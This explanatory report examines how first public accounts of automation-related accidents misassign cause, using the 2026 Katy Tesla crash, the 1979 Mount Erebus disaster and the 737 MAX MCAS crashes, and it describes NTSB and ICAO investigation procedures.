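# How first public accounts of automation accidents get the cause wrong

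## How the cause of an accident is established

On the evening of 19 June 2026, a Tesla ran off a residential street in Katy, Texas, and killed a woman inside her home. Within three hours, the local constable's office had passed on the driver's statement that the car was on autopilot, according to ABC13 Houston's *Woman killed, driver injured after Tesla crashes through Katy-area home, HCSO says* (2026). Twenty-six days later, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US federal agency that investigates transport accidents, reported in *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026) that the driver had overridden the self-driving feature by pressing the accelerator pedal to 100%.

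When an automated system is involved in an accident, someone in authority usually explains the accident before anyone has examined the machine's own records. The first public account is the first such explanation to reach the public. It can come from the police, a company, an armed force, a minister or an accident investigator. Many first public accounts may well be right. Others have a misassigned cause, which means they attribute an action to a person, machine or component that did not take it, or omit an action that later evidence shows was decisive.

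Automation makes it easier to get the cause wrong because control passes between the software and the operator (the person flying, driving or supervising the machine), and a bystander cannot see which of them has it. A car looks the same from the pavement whether its software or its driver is accelerating. Official documents tend to use "operator" for the airline or railway company, but here it always means the person.

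### Who speaks in the first hours, days and weeks

Police and rescue crews arrive first. Within an hour or two they can know where and when the accident happened, who is hurt, what the vehicle hit and what people at the scene say about it. They usually cannot read the machine's logs. If they give a cause at this stage, it most likely comes from a witness or the operator, who may be injured or frightened and has a stake in the explanation.

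The companies give their accounts next, sometimes on the same day. An airline knows when it bought the aircraft, when mechanics last inspected it and how long the crew had been on duty. A manufacturer knows how the equipment should work and may already have data that the vehicle transmitted. A company can therefore be better informed than the police, but it also has more to lose.

American investigators try to keep companies involved in an accident from publicly explaining it. In *Media Relations Following a Major Transportation Accident or Incident* (2024), the NTSB tells the companies' press officers that they can generally say after an accident whatever they could have said the day before. They can give the date of the last major inspection, but they can't say that the aircraft had no maintenance issues relevant to the accident, because that judgment belongs to the investigation. Manufacturers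 may not characterize how their equipment performed, suggest that the crew acted inadequately, or insist that their product played no harmful role. Together, these restrictions cover many of the ways a first public account can go wrong.

However, these rules bind only the "parties", meaning the companies, unions and public agencies that the NTSB admits to an investigation for their technical knowledge. The rules don't cover a minister or police department that never becomes a party. Parties agree to the rules at a meeting that investigators hold after reaching the scene, and by then the first public account may be several hours old.

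Investigators typically work on scene for four to ten days and try to brief the press once a day. According to the NTSB's *Media Resources*, the briefers give facts without commenting on what those facts might mean, and they do not announce a cause while on scene. Meanwhile, the recorders go to the agency's laboratory in Washington.

What the laboratory reads is the recorded data: logs that the machine made during the event. An airliner carries a flight data recorder and a cockpit voice recorder, air defence crews have radar tapes, and most modern cars have an event data recorder. The great merit of these logs is that the machine made them before anybody had a reason to explain anything. ICAO's *Annex 13 to the Convention on International Civil Aviation* (2024), the international rulebook for air accident investigation, requires the investigating state to have flight recorders read "without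 delay" and to make effective use of recordings from the ground as well. (ICAO is the International Civil Aviation Organization, a United Nations agency.)

The limits of recorded data are easy to forget once a dramatic number is released. A recorder holds only what its designers chose to store. It can show that a pedal was pressed to the floor without showing whether the driver panicked, mistook one pedal for the other or did it on purpose.

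### The thirty-day preliminary report

After the first weeks, investigators issue a preliminary report of the facts established so far, before making any finding of cause. The standard example is the thirty-day report in Annex 13, though its deadline is less strict than it sounds.

Under the July 2024 edition, a state that investigates an accident to an aircraft heavier than 2,250 kg must send a preliminary report to the other states involved and to ICAO within thirty days, unless it has already sent a fuller data report. This duty does not require the state to tell the public, and the state may mark the report confidential, according to ICAO's *Frequently Asked Questions*.

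For accidents that "draw heightened public attention", Annex 13 recommends that investigators release relevant facts in the early days and publish a written preliminary report within thirty days. Publishing the report is a Recommended Practice, which a state need only try to follow, whereas sending it to other governments is a Standard, which a state must follow unless it formally notifies ICAO that it cannot. ICAO's stated reason for releasing facts early is to help keep the information in the public domain as accurate as possible, so the drafters evidently had inaccurate first accounts in mind.

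If a state publishes nothing early, the first public account can remain the only one for a long time. The final report is due within twelve months "if possible". A state that misses that date must publish an interim statement on each anniversary of the accident.

For all forms of transport, the NTSB normally publishes a preliminary report about a month after an accident. The agency limits the report to facts and asks journalists not to use it to speculate about the cause, because it contains only part of the evidence. Journalists understandably do so anyway. After the preliminary report on the Katy crash, the Associated Press ran the headline *Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving feature wasn't to blame in crash* (2026), an inference most readers would draw. The report covered only the pedal, the speed and the path of the car, and every aspect of the crash remained under investigation.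 A preliminary report can disprove a factual claim in a first account without establishing what caused the accident.

### Probable cause and contributing factors

The probable cause is a safety investigator's formal finding of what most likely produced the accident, and it comes much later than the first public accounts. In the United States, the five members of the NTSB's board, whom the president nominates and the Senate confirms, vote on it. The NTSB's *The Investigative Process* gives 12 to 24 months as the usual target for completing an investigation. After an Army helicopter and an American Airlines jet collided near Washington on 29 January 2025, the board scheduled its vote for 27 January 2026, as The Air Current reported. The agency had pushed to finish that investigation within the year.

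By the time of the vote, investigators have interviewed people, tested parts and sometimes held a public hearing, so the board has much more evidence than anyone had at the start. Investigators also open a docket, a public file of the factual evidence. The parties can submit proposed conclusions, including a probable cause, and these go into the docket too. The agency's staff then draft the report, which the board may change. The final report replaces the preliminary one, according to the NTSB's *Aviation Accident*.

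A contributing factor is a condition or action that made the accident more likely or worse without being its main cause. Under ICAO's definition, a factor contributed if the accident would have been less probable, or its consequences less severe, without it. This definition is broad enough to include a blocked emergency exit even if the crash would have happened anyway, because people died who might have got out. ICAO defines causes as the actions, omissions, events or conditions that "led to the accident", and most causes in that sense would also meet the definition of a contributing factor.

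The overlap has led to a long-running argument about whether investigators should name causes at all. Under Annex 13, a state may list causes, contributing factors or both, and the list should include systemic ones as well as immediate ones. *Removal of "Causes" in Final Reports* (2023), from the international pilots' federation IFALPA, argues that the word "cause" has a strong potential for over-simplifying an accident and that "contributing factors" should replace it throughout. The pilots have a point, because when a report names a single cause, headlines tend to present it as the full explanation. But people would still ask which factor mattered most if the word were dropped, and an unranked list would leave each reader to decide.

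### Why safety investigators avoid blame

Investigators determine a probable cause without deciding guilt. Annex 13 makes prevention the sole objective of an investigation and requires states to keep investigations separate from any proceedings that apportion blame or liability. Under *49 C.F.R. § 831.4*, the NTSB likewise does not investigate to determine anyone's rights, liabilities or blame. If an event turns out to be a crime, the police or the FBI takes the lead.

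Investigators need the people who were at the controls to describe what they did, including their mistakes, and people who could be prosecuted have good reason to keep quiet. ICAO gives this as its reason for protecting witness statements and cockpit voice recordings. A state may release such records for purposes other than the investigation only if a designated authority decides that the benefit outweighs the likely harm to current and future investigations. ICAO also suggests that states consider barring the use of final reports as evidence in court.

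A court examines the facts to find out who broke a duty, while a safety investigator examines the same facts to find out what to change so that the accident does not happen again. The best change may have little to do with the person at fault. A train driver who ignores a speed limit can be fully responsible in law, even when the most useful remedy is a device that applies the brakes.

### Four kinds of error

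Misassigned causes in accidents with automation fall into four kinds:

1. A person takes the blame for what the machine did. After two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, early explanations pointed to maintenance and crews before the software that had pushed the aircraft's noses down.
2. A machine takes the blame for what a person did. In Katy the first account had the car on autopilot, and the log showed the accelerator pedal at 100%.
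3. The wrong component takes the blame. When trains on Singapore's Circle Line kept losing their signals in 2016, suspicion fell on interference from outside the railway, and the source was faulty hardware on a single train.
4. The wrong person takes the blame. After an Air New Zealand airliner hit Mount Erebus in Antarctica in 1979, the chief accident inspector blamed the pilots; a royal commission blamed the airline, whose staff had changed the flight plan without telling them.

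The boundaries between these errors are not exact. Engineers wrote the software and managers approved it, so "what the machine did" means only that the operator did not take the action in question. One accident can also involve several of these errors, either at once or in sequence as one explanation replaces another.

### Errors of fact and errors of weight

Some accounts are factually wrong about who or what acted. They attribute the accident to the software when the driver was pressing the pedal, or to the pilot when a computer moved the controls. Recorded data can often correct these errors quickly.

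Errors of weight are harder to settle. An account makes one when it treats the wrong one of several true causes as the one that mattered, and this can happen even when everyone agrees on what happened. In 2013 a train derailed on a curve near Santiago de Compostela in Spain, at more than twice the speed limit. Nobody seriously disputes that the driver braked too late. The argument is about how much the accident also depended on the absence of a system that would have slowed the train automatically. A recorder gives the train's speed at each second, but those readings can't show how much each cause mattered.

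ICAO's "what if" test does not resolve such a case either. The train would probably have stayed on the rails with either an attentive driver or automatic braking, so the driver's inattention and the lack of automatic braking both pass the test. Which cause deserves more weight depends partly on whether the aim is to punish someone or to prevent another accident. This report therefore counts an account as wrong in weight only if it left out a cause that later independent findings treated as decisive, not if it put the causes in a debatable order.

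The two kinds of error can occur together. The first account was right that the Katy driver had engaged the self-driving feature, which the NTSB confirmed, but it left out the pedal.

### How to tell that an account was wrong

This report tests each first public account against recorded data that emerged later and the findings of people independent of those who gave the account. The method is workable but not infallible, because logs need interpretation and independent investigators sometimes disagree with each other, as they did over Mount Erebus.

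International rules require the investigating state to send a draft of its final report to the other states involved, which usually have thirty days to comment and can get sixty. If investigators do not accept a technical objection, the objecting state can have it printed with the report. ICAO also requires the state to reopen a closed investigation if significant new evidence turns up. A final report is therefore the best account available when it is published, and a description of the accident should include any serious dispute that remains about the findings.

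A more serious limitation is that the sections ahead cover only accidents whose public account changed. Accidents whose first explanation held up were left out, so the cases cannot show how often first accounts are wrong, or whether people are wrongly blamed more often than machines. Answering either question would require a sample of accidents chosen without regard to whether their public accounts later changed, with each first account recorded at the time and checked later.

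An account changes only if somebody examines the evidence, and for most accidents nobody does. The NTSB investigates about 1,200 aviation accidents and incidents a year, but only about 60 rail, road, marine and pipeline accidents combined. So for nearly every car crash in the United States, no federal safety investigator checks what the police said on the first night, and a wrong account of one of those crashes would not have made the list either.

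## Air New Zealand Flight 901, 1979: pilots blamed for a changed flight plan

On 28 November 1979, an Air New Zealand DC-10 on a sightseeing trip to Antarctica flew into the lower slopes of Mount Erebus, a 12,450-foot volcano on Ross Island, killing all 257 people on board. New Zealand's chief inspector of air accidents soon had usable data from both flight recorders, but he wrongly blamed a decision by the captain. Ten months later, a royal commission blamed the airline instead.

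### The route in the computer

The DC-10 had an inertial navigation system, which works out an aircraft's position without any signal from the ground. Three independent units sensed the aircraft's every movement from the moment it left its parking place, and a computer averaged their results into a position five times a second. The crew typed in the route as a list of waypoints, each a latitude and longitude. When the captain selected "nav" mode, the autopilot flew from one waypoint to the next. Mahon (1981), in *Report of the Royal Commission to Inquire into the Crash*, noted that after an eight-hour flight between Auckland and Honolulu, such a system would be no more than a mile off its programmed track. Because the aircraft followed that track so closely, its safety at low level depended heavily on the coordinates entered.

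Air New Zealand kept its Antarctic flight plan in a computer in Auckland and printed a copy for each crew. The last waypoint before the turn for home was near McMurdo Station, an American base at the southern end of Ross Island. The approved route to it from Cape Hallett, 337 nautical miles to the north, passed almost directly over Mount Erebus.

When staff loaded the flight plan into the computer in 1978, the airline's chief navigator, by his own account, mistyped the longitude of the last waypoint as 164°48′ E instead of 166°48′ E. The different digit moved the final leg away from the volcano to the middle of McMurdo Sound, which was flat sea ice about 40 miles wide and was also used by military aircraft. The new route was safer, and it stayed in the computer for 14 months. Mahon suspected that the navigators had moved the waypoint on purpose, but he made no finding on whether they had.

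Two weeks before the accident, a captain back from Antarctica told the airline that the waypoint was about 27 miles west of the TACAN, a military radio beacon at McMurdo. He suggested only that the airline tell crews about the distance. By the time his suggestion reached the computer, it had become an instruction to move the waypoint to the beacon. Staff made the change at about 1.40 a.m. on 28 November, roughly six hours before Flight 901 left Auckland, and nobody told the crew.

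| When | Longitude of the last waypoint | Where the final leg led |
|---|---|---|
| Late 1977 | 166°41′ E | Over Ross Island to an older beacon at McMurdo |
| 1978 to 27 November 1979 | 164°48′ E | Down McMurdo Sound |
| 28 November 1979 | 166°58′ E | Over Mount Erebus to the TACAN |

At that latitude, a degree of longitude is only about 12.6 nautical miles wide, so the overnight change of 2°10′ moved the end of the route about 27 nautical miles (50 km) east.

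### What the crew expected and what they saw

Captain Jim Collins and First Officer Greg Cassin had attended the airline's Antarctic briefing 19 days before the flight, where they saw a printout with the old coordinates. According to *Aircraft Accident Report No. 79-139* (Chippindale, 1980), the three charts of the area on display there all showed the track passing west of Erebus, but the slide commentary described the mountain as straight ahead and the base as 20 miles beyond it. Neither pilot had been to Antarctica before. On the morning of the flight, the crew typed in the coordinates from the new printout, evidently without noticing that two digits of the longitude had changed.

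As the aircraft approached, the American controllers at McMurdo reported low cloud with a base of about 2,000 feet and 40 miles of visibility underneath. They offered to guide the aircraft down to 1,500 feet by radar, but their radar never picked it up and the crew could barely reach them on short-range radio, because Mount Erebus was in the way.

About 40 miles out, Collins found a large gap in the cloud. He took the aircraft out of nav mode, descended through the gap in two wide circles and then selected nav again. The aircraft rejoined its programmed track and levelled off at 2,000 feet, then at 1,500, heading for the mountain at 260 knots.

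The air was clear, and passengers' photographs, some taken seconds before the impact, show coastlines ten miles or more away on both sides. The crew could not see the slope ahead because of whiteout, which needs only an even white surface and light without shadows. Under unbroken cloud, light reflects back and forth between the snow and the cloud until it comes from every direction. The horizon disappears, and a snow slope can look like a flat plain stretching for miles. On the cockpit voice recording, none of the five people on the flight deck says they can see the mountain. Collins had just decided to climb away and was discussing with Cassin which way to turn when the ground proximity alarm sounded, about six seconds before impact.

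### The captain's decision as probable cause

The airline spoke publicly about the coordinates before the investigators did. On 1 January 1980 the *Auckland Star* reported that someone had changed the coordinates without telling the crew, and that this was said to be the main cause of the crash. Air New Zealand's chief executive, Morrison Davis, denied the report, saying that the correct coordinates were in the aircraft's computer when it left Auckland. His statement was true, but it left out that the coordinates had been changed during the night and that the crew did not know.

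Ron Chippindale, the chief inspector, signed his report on 31 May 1980, and the minister of transport released it on 12 June. Mahon quotes its finding that the probable cause was the captain's decision to keep flying low although the surface and horizon ahead were hard to make out and the crew was "not certain of their position", together with the crew's later failure to detect the rising ground.

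Chippindale's main reason was altitude. The approved minimum was 16,000 feet until the aircraft had passed McMurdo. After that, crews could descend to 6,000 feet, but only in a sector south of the mountain and in good visibility with no snow showers. A notice repeating these limits had gone out three weeks before the flight, and investigators found a copy in the cockpit wreckage. Chippindale also believed that the flight engineers had become uneasy during the descent. *The CVR Transcript Controversy*, on erebus.co.nz, points out that he relied on the cockpit voice recorder transcript for this and for the claim that the crew were unsure where they were.

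Chippindale criticised the airline and its regulator, the Civil Aviation Division. He listed gaps in the briefing and faulted the checks that had failed to catch a wrong longitude for 14 months. Mahon later complained that the report did not make the overnight change clear. That was a little unfair, since Chippindale wrote that the crew had seen the old coordinates at their briefing, that the flight plan on the day had the corrected ones, and that nobody had mentioned the correction before departure. But he did not treat these facts as a cause, because he had found no evidence that the old flight plan had misled the crew.

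His idea of a probable cause also inclined him to blame the pilots. Shortly before the report came out, he told reporters that he could not say definitely what had caused the crash, and he described the probable cause as "the last thing" in the chain, according to PA's *No ‘definite’ cause found for DC10 Erebus crash*. Pilots are usually the last people who can prevent a crash, so an investigator who uses this method will tend to blame them even when the trouble started in an office.

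### The evidence that moved the cause to the airline

Peter Mahon, a High Court judge, heard 75 days of evidence as the sole royal commissioner. The most important question was where Collins thought the programmed track would take him.

Collins's widow and two daughters said that on the night before the flight he had worked at home for an hour and a half or more with maps, his atlas and a ruler or similar instrument. He told both daughters that the aircraft would fly down McMurdo Sound. He took the atlas with him, and nobody has seen it since. No lawyer at the hearings cross-examined the family about the maps and instruments. Mahon concluded that Collins had plotted the final leg from the coordinates he had seen at the briefing.

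The flight data recorder supported this reading. It showed that Collins had put the aircraft back on its programmed track at low level a little over six minutes before impact. A pilot unsure of his position would have had little reason to do that, and one who knew where the track led would never have done it. Chippindale had the same recording, which showed the aircraft's exact track but not which track the captain thought he was following.

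Mahon also decided that two remarks in the transcript had not been made as printed. Both had strongly influenced public opinion. One was "bit thick here eh Bert?", although nobody on the flight deck was called Bert, and the other was an apparent reference to flying on instruments. Most of the doubtful phrases came from unidentified people behind the pilots. The pilots' voices were clear, and neither pilot expressed doubt about the aircraft's position. The transcript remains in dispute, and access to the original tape is barred until 2049, according to Te Ara, the New Zealand government's online encyclopedia.

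When he testified, Chippindale conceded that the crew had been mistaken about where their flight path ran in relation to Ross Island. He explained that he had used "no evidence" to mean that no eyewitness had watched Collins plot the track.

Mahon listed ten factors, including the whiteout and Collins's decision to descend, and held that the crash would not have happened if any one of them had been absent. He named the airline's act of "changing the computer track of the aircraft without telling the aircrew" as the dominant cause. He blamed "incompetent administrative airline procedures" more than the individuals who had made the mistake. Flight operations staff had passed decisions about the waypoint to one another by word of mouth, and the inquiry found no memorandum ordering or confirming the change. Mahon also named two lesser causes, both failures of the Civil Aviation Division, which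 had not made sure that crews received a map with the track drawn on it and had dropped a requirement that captains first fly the route under supervision.

Mahon blamed the accident on the airline, which had briefed the pilots on one set of coordinates and given them another, and not on the pilots' flying or the equipment. The second set did match the approved route. The manufacturer of the navigation computers read their memory after the crash and confirmed that the crew had entered the final part of the route exactly as printed. Unlike the software on the Boeing 737 MAX, which pushed the aircraft's nose down against the pilots' efforts, the DC-10's system followed the route its crew had entered.

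### How well the two findings hold up

Chippindale's argument about altitude is still a good one. A minimum safe altitude exists largely to protect crews who are wrong about their position, and Mahon conceded that at 16,000 feet the aircraft would have cleared the mountain whatever flight plan was in its computer.

Mahon concluded that the altitude limits were no longer followed. From October 1977, flights to McMurdo regularly descended to between 1,500 and 3,000 feet, and briefing officers told captains they could descend to any level the American controllers approved. The airline denied knowing about this, but its own staff newsletter had described a flight at 2,000 feet, and it had paid to distribute 978,620 copies of a publication with an article about another at about 3,000. This evidence largely clears Collins of recklessness, since he did what his colleagues did and what the airline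 advertised. Altitude may still have mattered, and if anything the evidence adds a second failure by the airline, which had let the limits lapse even though they were its main protection against a navigation error.

Collins could also have discovered the mistake in other ways. The instruments displayed the aircraft's latitude and longitude throughout. On the track that Mahon believed Collins had plotted, the aircraft should have passed just west of Beaufort Island, but the passengers' photographs placed it about six miles east of the island. Mahon replied that a captain who had never been there would not have recognised the island. One of his own expert witnesses, a Canadian with long experience of flying over snow, said that the view ahead would have been a warning to any experienced polar pilot, but added that Collins had needed only a brief time to decide to leave.

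Mahon nevertheless concluded that no crew error contributed to the disaster. That seems too generous, because both the low altitude and the missed checks meet ICAO's test for a contributing factor.

But Chippindale's finding cannot explain why two careful and experienced pilots would deliberately lock their aircraft onto a line through a volcano and fly along it at 1,500 feet without voicing concern. Mahon's finding easily explains this. It also explains why earlier crews had flown just as low in the same area and come home, since they had been over the sound and Flight 901 was not. Chippindale was probably wrong that the crew were uncertain of their position, and that error led him to leave the decisive cause out of his conclusion.

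Chippindale did not accept this. He wrote a commentary with 66 points of disagreement and argued that even perfect preparation would not excuse a crew for hitting high ground covered by cloud.

### What the courts overturned, and the 2019 apology

Mahon went beyond the cause of the crash. He rejected the evidence of several airline witnesses, including their claim that they had thought the waypoint was moving only about two miles, and accused them of "an orchestrated litany of lies". In October 1981 the airline, Davis and Ian Gemmell, a senior pilot in its management, asked the Court of Appeal to set aside these and related findings. The case did not cover the causes of the disaster, as erebus.co.nz's *Court of Appeal Judgement* stresses.

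*Judgments of the Court of Appeal of New Zealand*, by Cooke, Richardson and colleagues, quashed Mahon's order that the airline pay $150,000 toward the cost of the inquiry, on the ground that he had accused people of a conspiracy without giving them a fair chance to answer. The Privy Council in London, then New Zealand's highest court, dismissed Mahon's appeal in 1983 and agreed that he had breached natural justice.

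The Privy Council did not overturn Mahon's account of the crash. In a passage of the judgment reproduced on a pilots' forum in *Erebus site launched* (2010), the judges wrote that his report "convincingly clears" Collins and Cassin of negligence, and noted that nobody had challenged this. They said the most important reason Mahon could reject the finding of pilot error was the family's testimony, which Chippindale had not had. Since the cause was not in dispute before them, their remarks support Mahon's finding but are not a ruling on it.

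On the fortieth anniversary of the crash, 28 November 2019, Prime Minister Jacinda Ardern apologised on the government's behalf for the actions of the airline, which the state had owned outright in 1979. She repeated that the pilots were not responsible. She followed Mahon's account and presented no new evidence. Chippindale's report is still in circulation. The Transport Accident Investigation Commission, a government agency, has issued an exact digital copy, with a note on the cover that the report is not one of its own.

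## Boeing 737 MAX, 2018 and 2019: maintenance and crews blamed before the software

Lion Air Flight 610, a Boeing 737 MAX, crashed in Indonesia on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board. Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302, also a 737 MAX, crashed on 10 March 2019, killing 157. Software that most pilots had never heard of played a central part in both crashes. Between the crashes, Boeing's public account of the first focused on the airline's maintenance and on what the pilots might have failed to do. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, let the 737 MAX keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software.

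### How MCAS worked

The software was the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS. Boeing wanted the MAX to handle like earlier 737s when its nose was pointing too high, as Creedy (2019) explains in *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy*. MCAS worked only when a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps retracted. (Flaps are the panels that extend from the wings for take-off and landing.)

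MCAS depended on the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. The aircraft had a sensor on each side to measure it, but MCAS used only one at a time. When the reading passed a threshold, the software tilted the horizontal stabilizer, a large surface on the tail, for up to ten seconds to bring the nose down. A pilot could stop and reverse the movement with the electric trim switches, but MCAS could start again five seconds after the pilot released them. If the sensor was stuck on a high reading, the cycle would repeat until somebody turned off the electric trim with two cutout switches.

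Almost no pilots knew about MCAS. In March 2016 the FAA approved Boeing's request to remove it from the pilots' operations manual, according to *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure. One of Boeing's main goals was for pilots to need no simulator training to fly the MAX.

Some Boeing employees had asked about the risks of MCAS before the crashes. In June 2016 one asked what would happen if the angle-of-attack reading was faulty, and an engineer replied that MCAS would shut down immediately. Another engineer asked whether repeated activations were a safety problem. A colleague thought not, except that a pilot could fight MCAS and "over time find themselves in a large mistrim". In a 2012 simulator session, a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted activation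 and had found the result "catastrophic". FAA guidance assumed that pilots would respond in four seconds. Boeing told the committee that it could find no record of sharing the simulator result with the FAA.

### The crew that survived the fault

The Lion Air aircraft began showing speed and altitude faults on 26 October 2018. Two days later, mechanics in Denpasar, on Bali, replaced the left angle-of-attack sensor. The replacement was off by 21 degrees, and the installation test did not reveal the error, according to the final report by KNKT, Indonesia's transport safety investigator (*Aircraft Accident Investigation Report*, 2019).

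On the next flight, from Denpasar to Jakarta, the captain's stick shaker, which rattles the control column to warn that the aircraft is close to a stall, came on and stayed on. The displays on the two sides of the cockpit showed different speeds and altitudes, and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. The crew used the cutout switches, trimmed the aircraft by hand for the rest of the flight and landed in Jakarta.

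They then reported some of the faults but did not mention the stick shaker or the cutout switches. They also did not report a disagreement between the two angle-of-attack sensors, because the alert for it did not work on that aircraft. Boeing had intended the alert to be standard, but a software error had disabled it on every MAX whose buyer had not paid for an optional indicator, which was more than 80% of the fleet. Boeing had known about the error since August 2017 and planned to correct it in 2020. The missing alert mattered because KNKT concluded that only the repair procedure for a sensor disagreement would have fixed the aircraft.

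### Eleven minutes on Flight 610

The same aircraft took off from Jakarta the next morning with the same fault. The stick shaker started as the nose wheel left the runway. Two minutes later the flaps finished retracting, and the automatic trim pushed the nose down for about ten seconds. The captain had the flaps extended again, which kept MCAS from activating, but less than three minutes later they were retracted again. The cockpit voice recorder picked up no discussion of this.

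From then on, MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down, and each time the crew trimmed it back up. KNKT's timeline shows 21 activations in a little over five minutes, during which the aircraft stayed near 5,000 feet. While the captain countered the software, the first officer answered frequent instructions from air traffic control and looked for the checklist for unreliable airspeed, which took him more than a minute to find. Neither pilot recognised the problem as a runaway stabilizer, the emergency the cutout switches are designed for.

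The captain then asked the first officer to take over. The timeline shows no warning from the captain about the trimming he had been doing. The first officer also trimmed nose-up, but in shorter bursts, totaling 13 seconds against more than 20 seconds of nose-down trim. In under a minute, the stabilizer went from 5.4 units of trim to 0.3. The first officer was pulling on the control column with 93 pounds of force when the aircraft entered its final dive.

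The pilots therefore had a way to recover, and the crew of the previous flight had used it. The captain controlled the aircraft for long enough that surprise alone cannot explain why he did not find it. But he faced several contradictory warnings and a system that nobody had told him about.

### Boeing's account in November 2018

On 6 November, Boeing sent airlines a bulletin that described the repeated nose-down movement quite accurately and directed pilots to the existing runaway stabilizer procedure, but did not name MCAS. In a public statement the next day, Boeing (2018) also referred to "erroneous input" from a sensor and to existing procedures. Boeing thus attributed the problem to a faulty part and relied on pilots to correct it, without mentioning that it had designed software that could act on one bad reading.

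The FAA's emergency directive of 7 November warned that a single faulty sensor could set off repeated nose-down commands, but it did not name MCAS either. FAA staff had included the name in a draft, then removed it. The agency's administrator, Stephen Dickson, later told Congress that an unfamiliar name might have confused pilots in an emergency, when they needed to recognise a runaway stabilizer rather than troubleshoot MCAS. That is a reasonable argument for leaving the name out of a checklist, but a poor one for not explaining MCAS to pilots before they flew. Mica Endsley, a former chief scientist of the US Air Force, told the same committee that the warnings in an MCAS failure differed significantly from those in an ordinary runaway, which slowed diagnosis.

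Airlines pressed Boeing for more information, and on 10 November it sent them a technical description of MCAS. Within two days the *Seattle Times* reported that US pilots had not known about the system. Commentators disagreed about what this meant. A *Forbes* headline raised questions about "Autopilot And Pilot Skills", while *USA Today*'s editorial board argued that pilots must know about every change to their aircraft. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, includes both articles in *Incident 3*, its entry on the crashes.

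On 27 November Boeing officials met the American Airlines pilots' union. One Boeing official described MCAS as "just a little bit of software in the flight control system". The officials denied that a single failure could defeat the design, arguing that the trained pilot was part of the system and would act as the backup. A union official replied that the Lion Air pilots "didn't even know the damn system was on the airplane". The Boeing officials also said that the company was working on changes, including one to stop MCAS from activating repeatedly, and that these might be ready in about six weeks.

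KNKT published its preliminary report, *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2018), the following day. The report's flight recorder data showed the pilots struggling against MCAS until the crash, as AIN's *Report on Lion Air Flight 610 Raises More Questions* (2018) noted. According to DW's *Crashed Lion Air plane not airworthy* (2018), the investigators said that the aircraft had not been airworthy and should not have kept flying, but that it was too early to tell whether the automatic system had contributed to the crash.

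Boeing (2018) responded within hours with a statement so detailed that FlightGlobal called it "an unusual move". Boeing reviewed the maintenance history at length and pointed out that the report contained no records of how mechanics had installed or calibrated the new sensor. It then described the previous flight crew's use of the cutout switches. For Flight 610, it noted that the report "does not state whether the pilots performed the runaway stabilizer procedure". It also said the MAX was "as safe as any airplane that has ever flown the skies".

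Most of this was accurate. Maintenance had failed, and the crew had not used the cutout switches. The trouble is what Boeing left out:

- It mentioned "automatic nose down trim" without naming the software responsible.
- It did not say that MCAS relied on one sensor.
- It quoted the pilots' manual as the source of the correct procedure, but not that Boeing had removed MCAS from that manual.
- It said nothing of the redesign that its own officials had discussed with the union the day before.

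Boeing never wrote that the pilots had caused the crash, but readers could easily draw that conclusion. The Associated Press (2018) reported that Boeing had noted "actions by the flight crew that led to the crash". The NTSB forbids companies in its own investigations to suggest that a crew acted inadequately, but Indonesia led this investigation, and Boeing implied this while mostly summarising an official report. Two days later, Boeing was still "going all out to reassure pilots and customers", Meyer (2018) wrote in *Boeing 737 MAX Is Safe to Fly, Company Reassures Pilots and Customers*.

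### The December risk estimate

On 3 December 2018 FAA engineers estimated that if Boeing left MCAS as it was, the MAX fleet would have more than 15 fatal crashes over its lifetime, killing over 2,900 people, even with the emergency directive in force. They assumed 4,800 aircraft and a lifetime of 30 years, which works out to about one crash every two years. An FAA review board in Seattle considered the estimate on 11 December, and the aircraft kept flying.

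The decision was less reckless than those totals suggest. Most of the predicted crashes were far in the future, when thousands of MAXs would be in service, and the FAA expected a fix by July 2019. If the predicted crashes are spread evenly over all the aircraft and years, a fleet of under 400 had roughly a one-in-40 chance of another fatal crash in those seven months. Many people would still find that risk too high for an airliner.

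The bigger problem was the estimate's assumption that only one pilot in 100 would fail to respond correctly. By then two Lion Air crews had faced the fault, and one had lost the aircraft. Two flights are far too few to establish a rate, but if half of all crews failed, the risk would be 50 times higher, and the FAA should have expected more than one crash before the fix arrived. The estimate therefore depended heavily on the idea in Boeing's statements that a reminder to pilots had dealt with most of the danger.

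It is unclear how far up the agency the estimate went. Ali Bahrami, the FAA's head of aviation safety, told committee staff that he was not familiar with its details. He defended letting the aircraft fly, arguing that "pilots are part of the system". Dickson testified in December 2019 that the FAA had not really known the root cause when it made the estimate. He later wrote that the agency had known after the accident that a faulty sensor had triggered MCAS, and had already decided on a design change when it issued the directive.

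The committee's Democratic staff wrote the House report, and Republican members called it "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. Its conclusions about motive deserve some caution, but the dates and figures above come from FAA and Boeing documents that it cites. In 2023 the Transportation Department's inspector general found that the FAA's steps after the accidents were consistent with its usual risk process, as HSToday reported. If so, the process was inadequate, because it relied so heavily on a guess about pilots.

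### What was known before the second crash

The table lists the main events between the two crashes. The entry for early January 2019 comes from The Columbian's account of an inspector general's report, and the others come from the House committee.

| Date | What Boeing or the FAA knew or did |
|---|---|
| 6–7 November 2018 | Both warned pilots that one faulty sensor could cause repeated nose-down trim. The FAA had decided that the permanent remedy was a design change. |
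| 10 November | Boeing described MCAS to airlines. |
| 27 November | Boeing told American Airlines pilots that a fix might take about six weeks. |
| 3–11 December | The FAA estimated more than 15 further fatal crashes without a fix. |
| 13 December | The FAA required Boeing to propose pilot training for the revised MCAS. |
| 17 December | Boeing told the FAA that its failure assessment had not analysed bad data from a single sensor, and that it had not redone the assessment after changing MCAS during flight tests. It found no breach of the rules. |
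| Early January 2019 | The FAA began asking Boeing detailed questions about MCAS. |
| 30 January | Boeing wrote that the differences due to MCAS did not affect flight safety, and proposed training by written material only. |
| 8 February | An FAA draft review found no breach of the rules by Boeing. |
| 14 February | Bahrami and his colleagues described the Lion Air crash to two members of Congress as a "one-off". |
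| 1 March | The FAA agreed to test Boeing's training proposal in simulators on 13 March, but warned that it might not be enough. |

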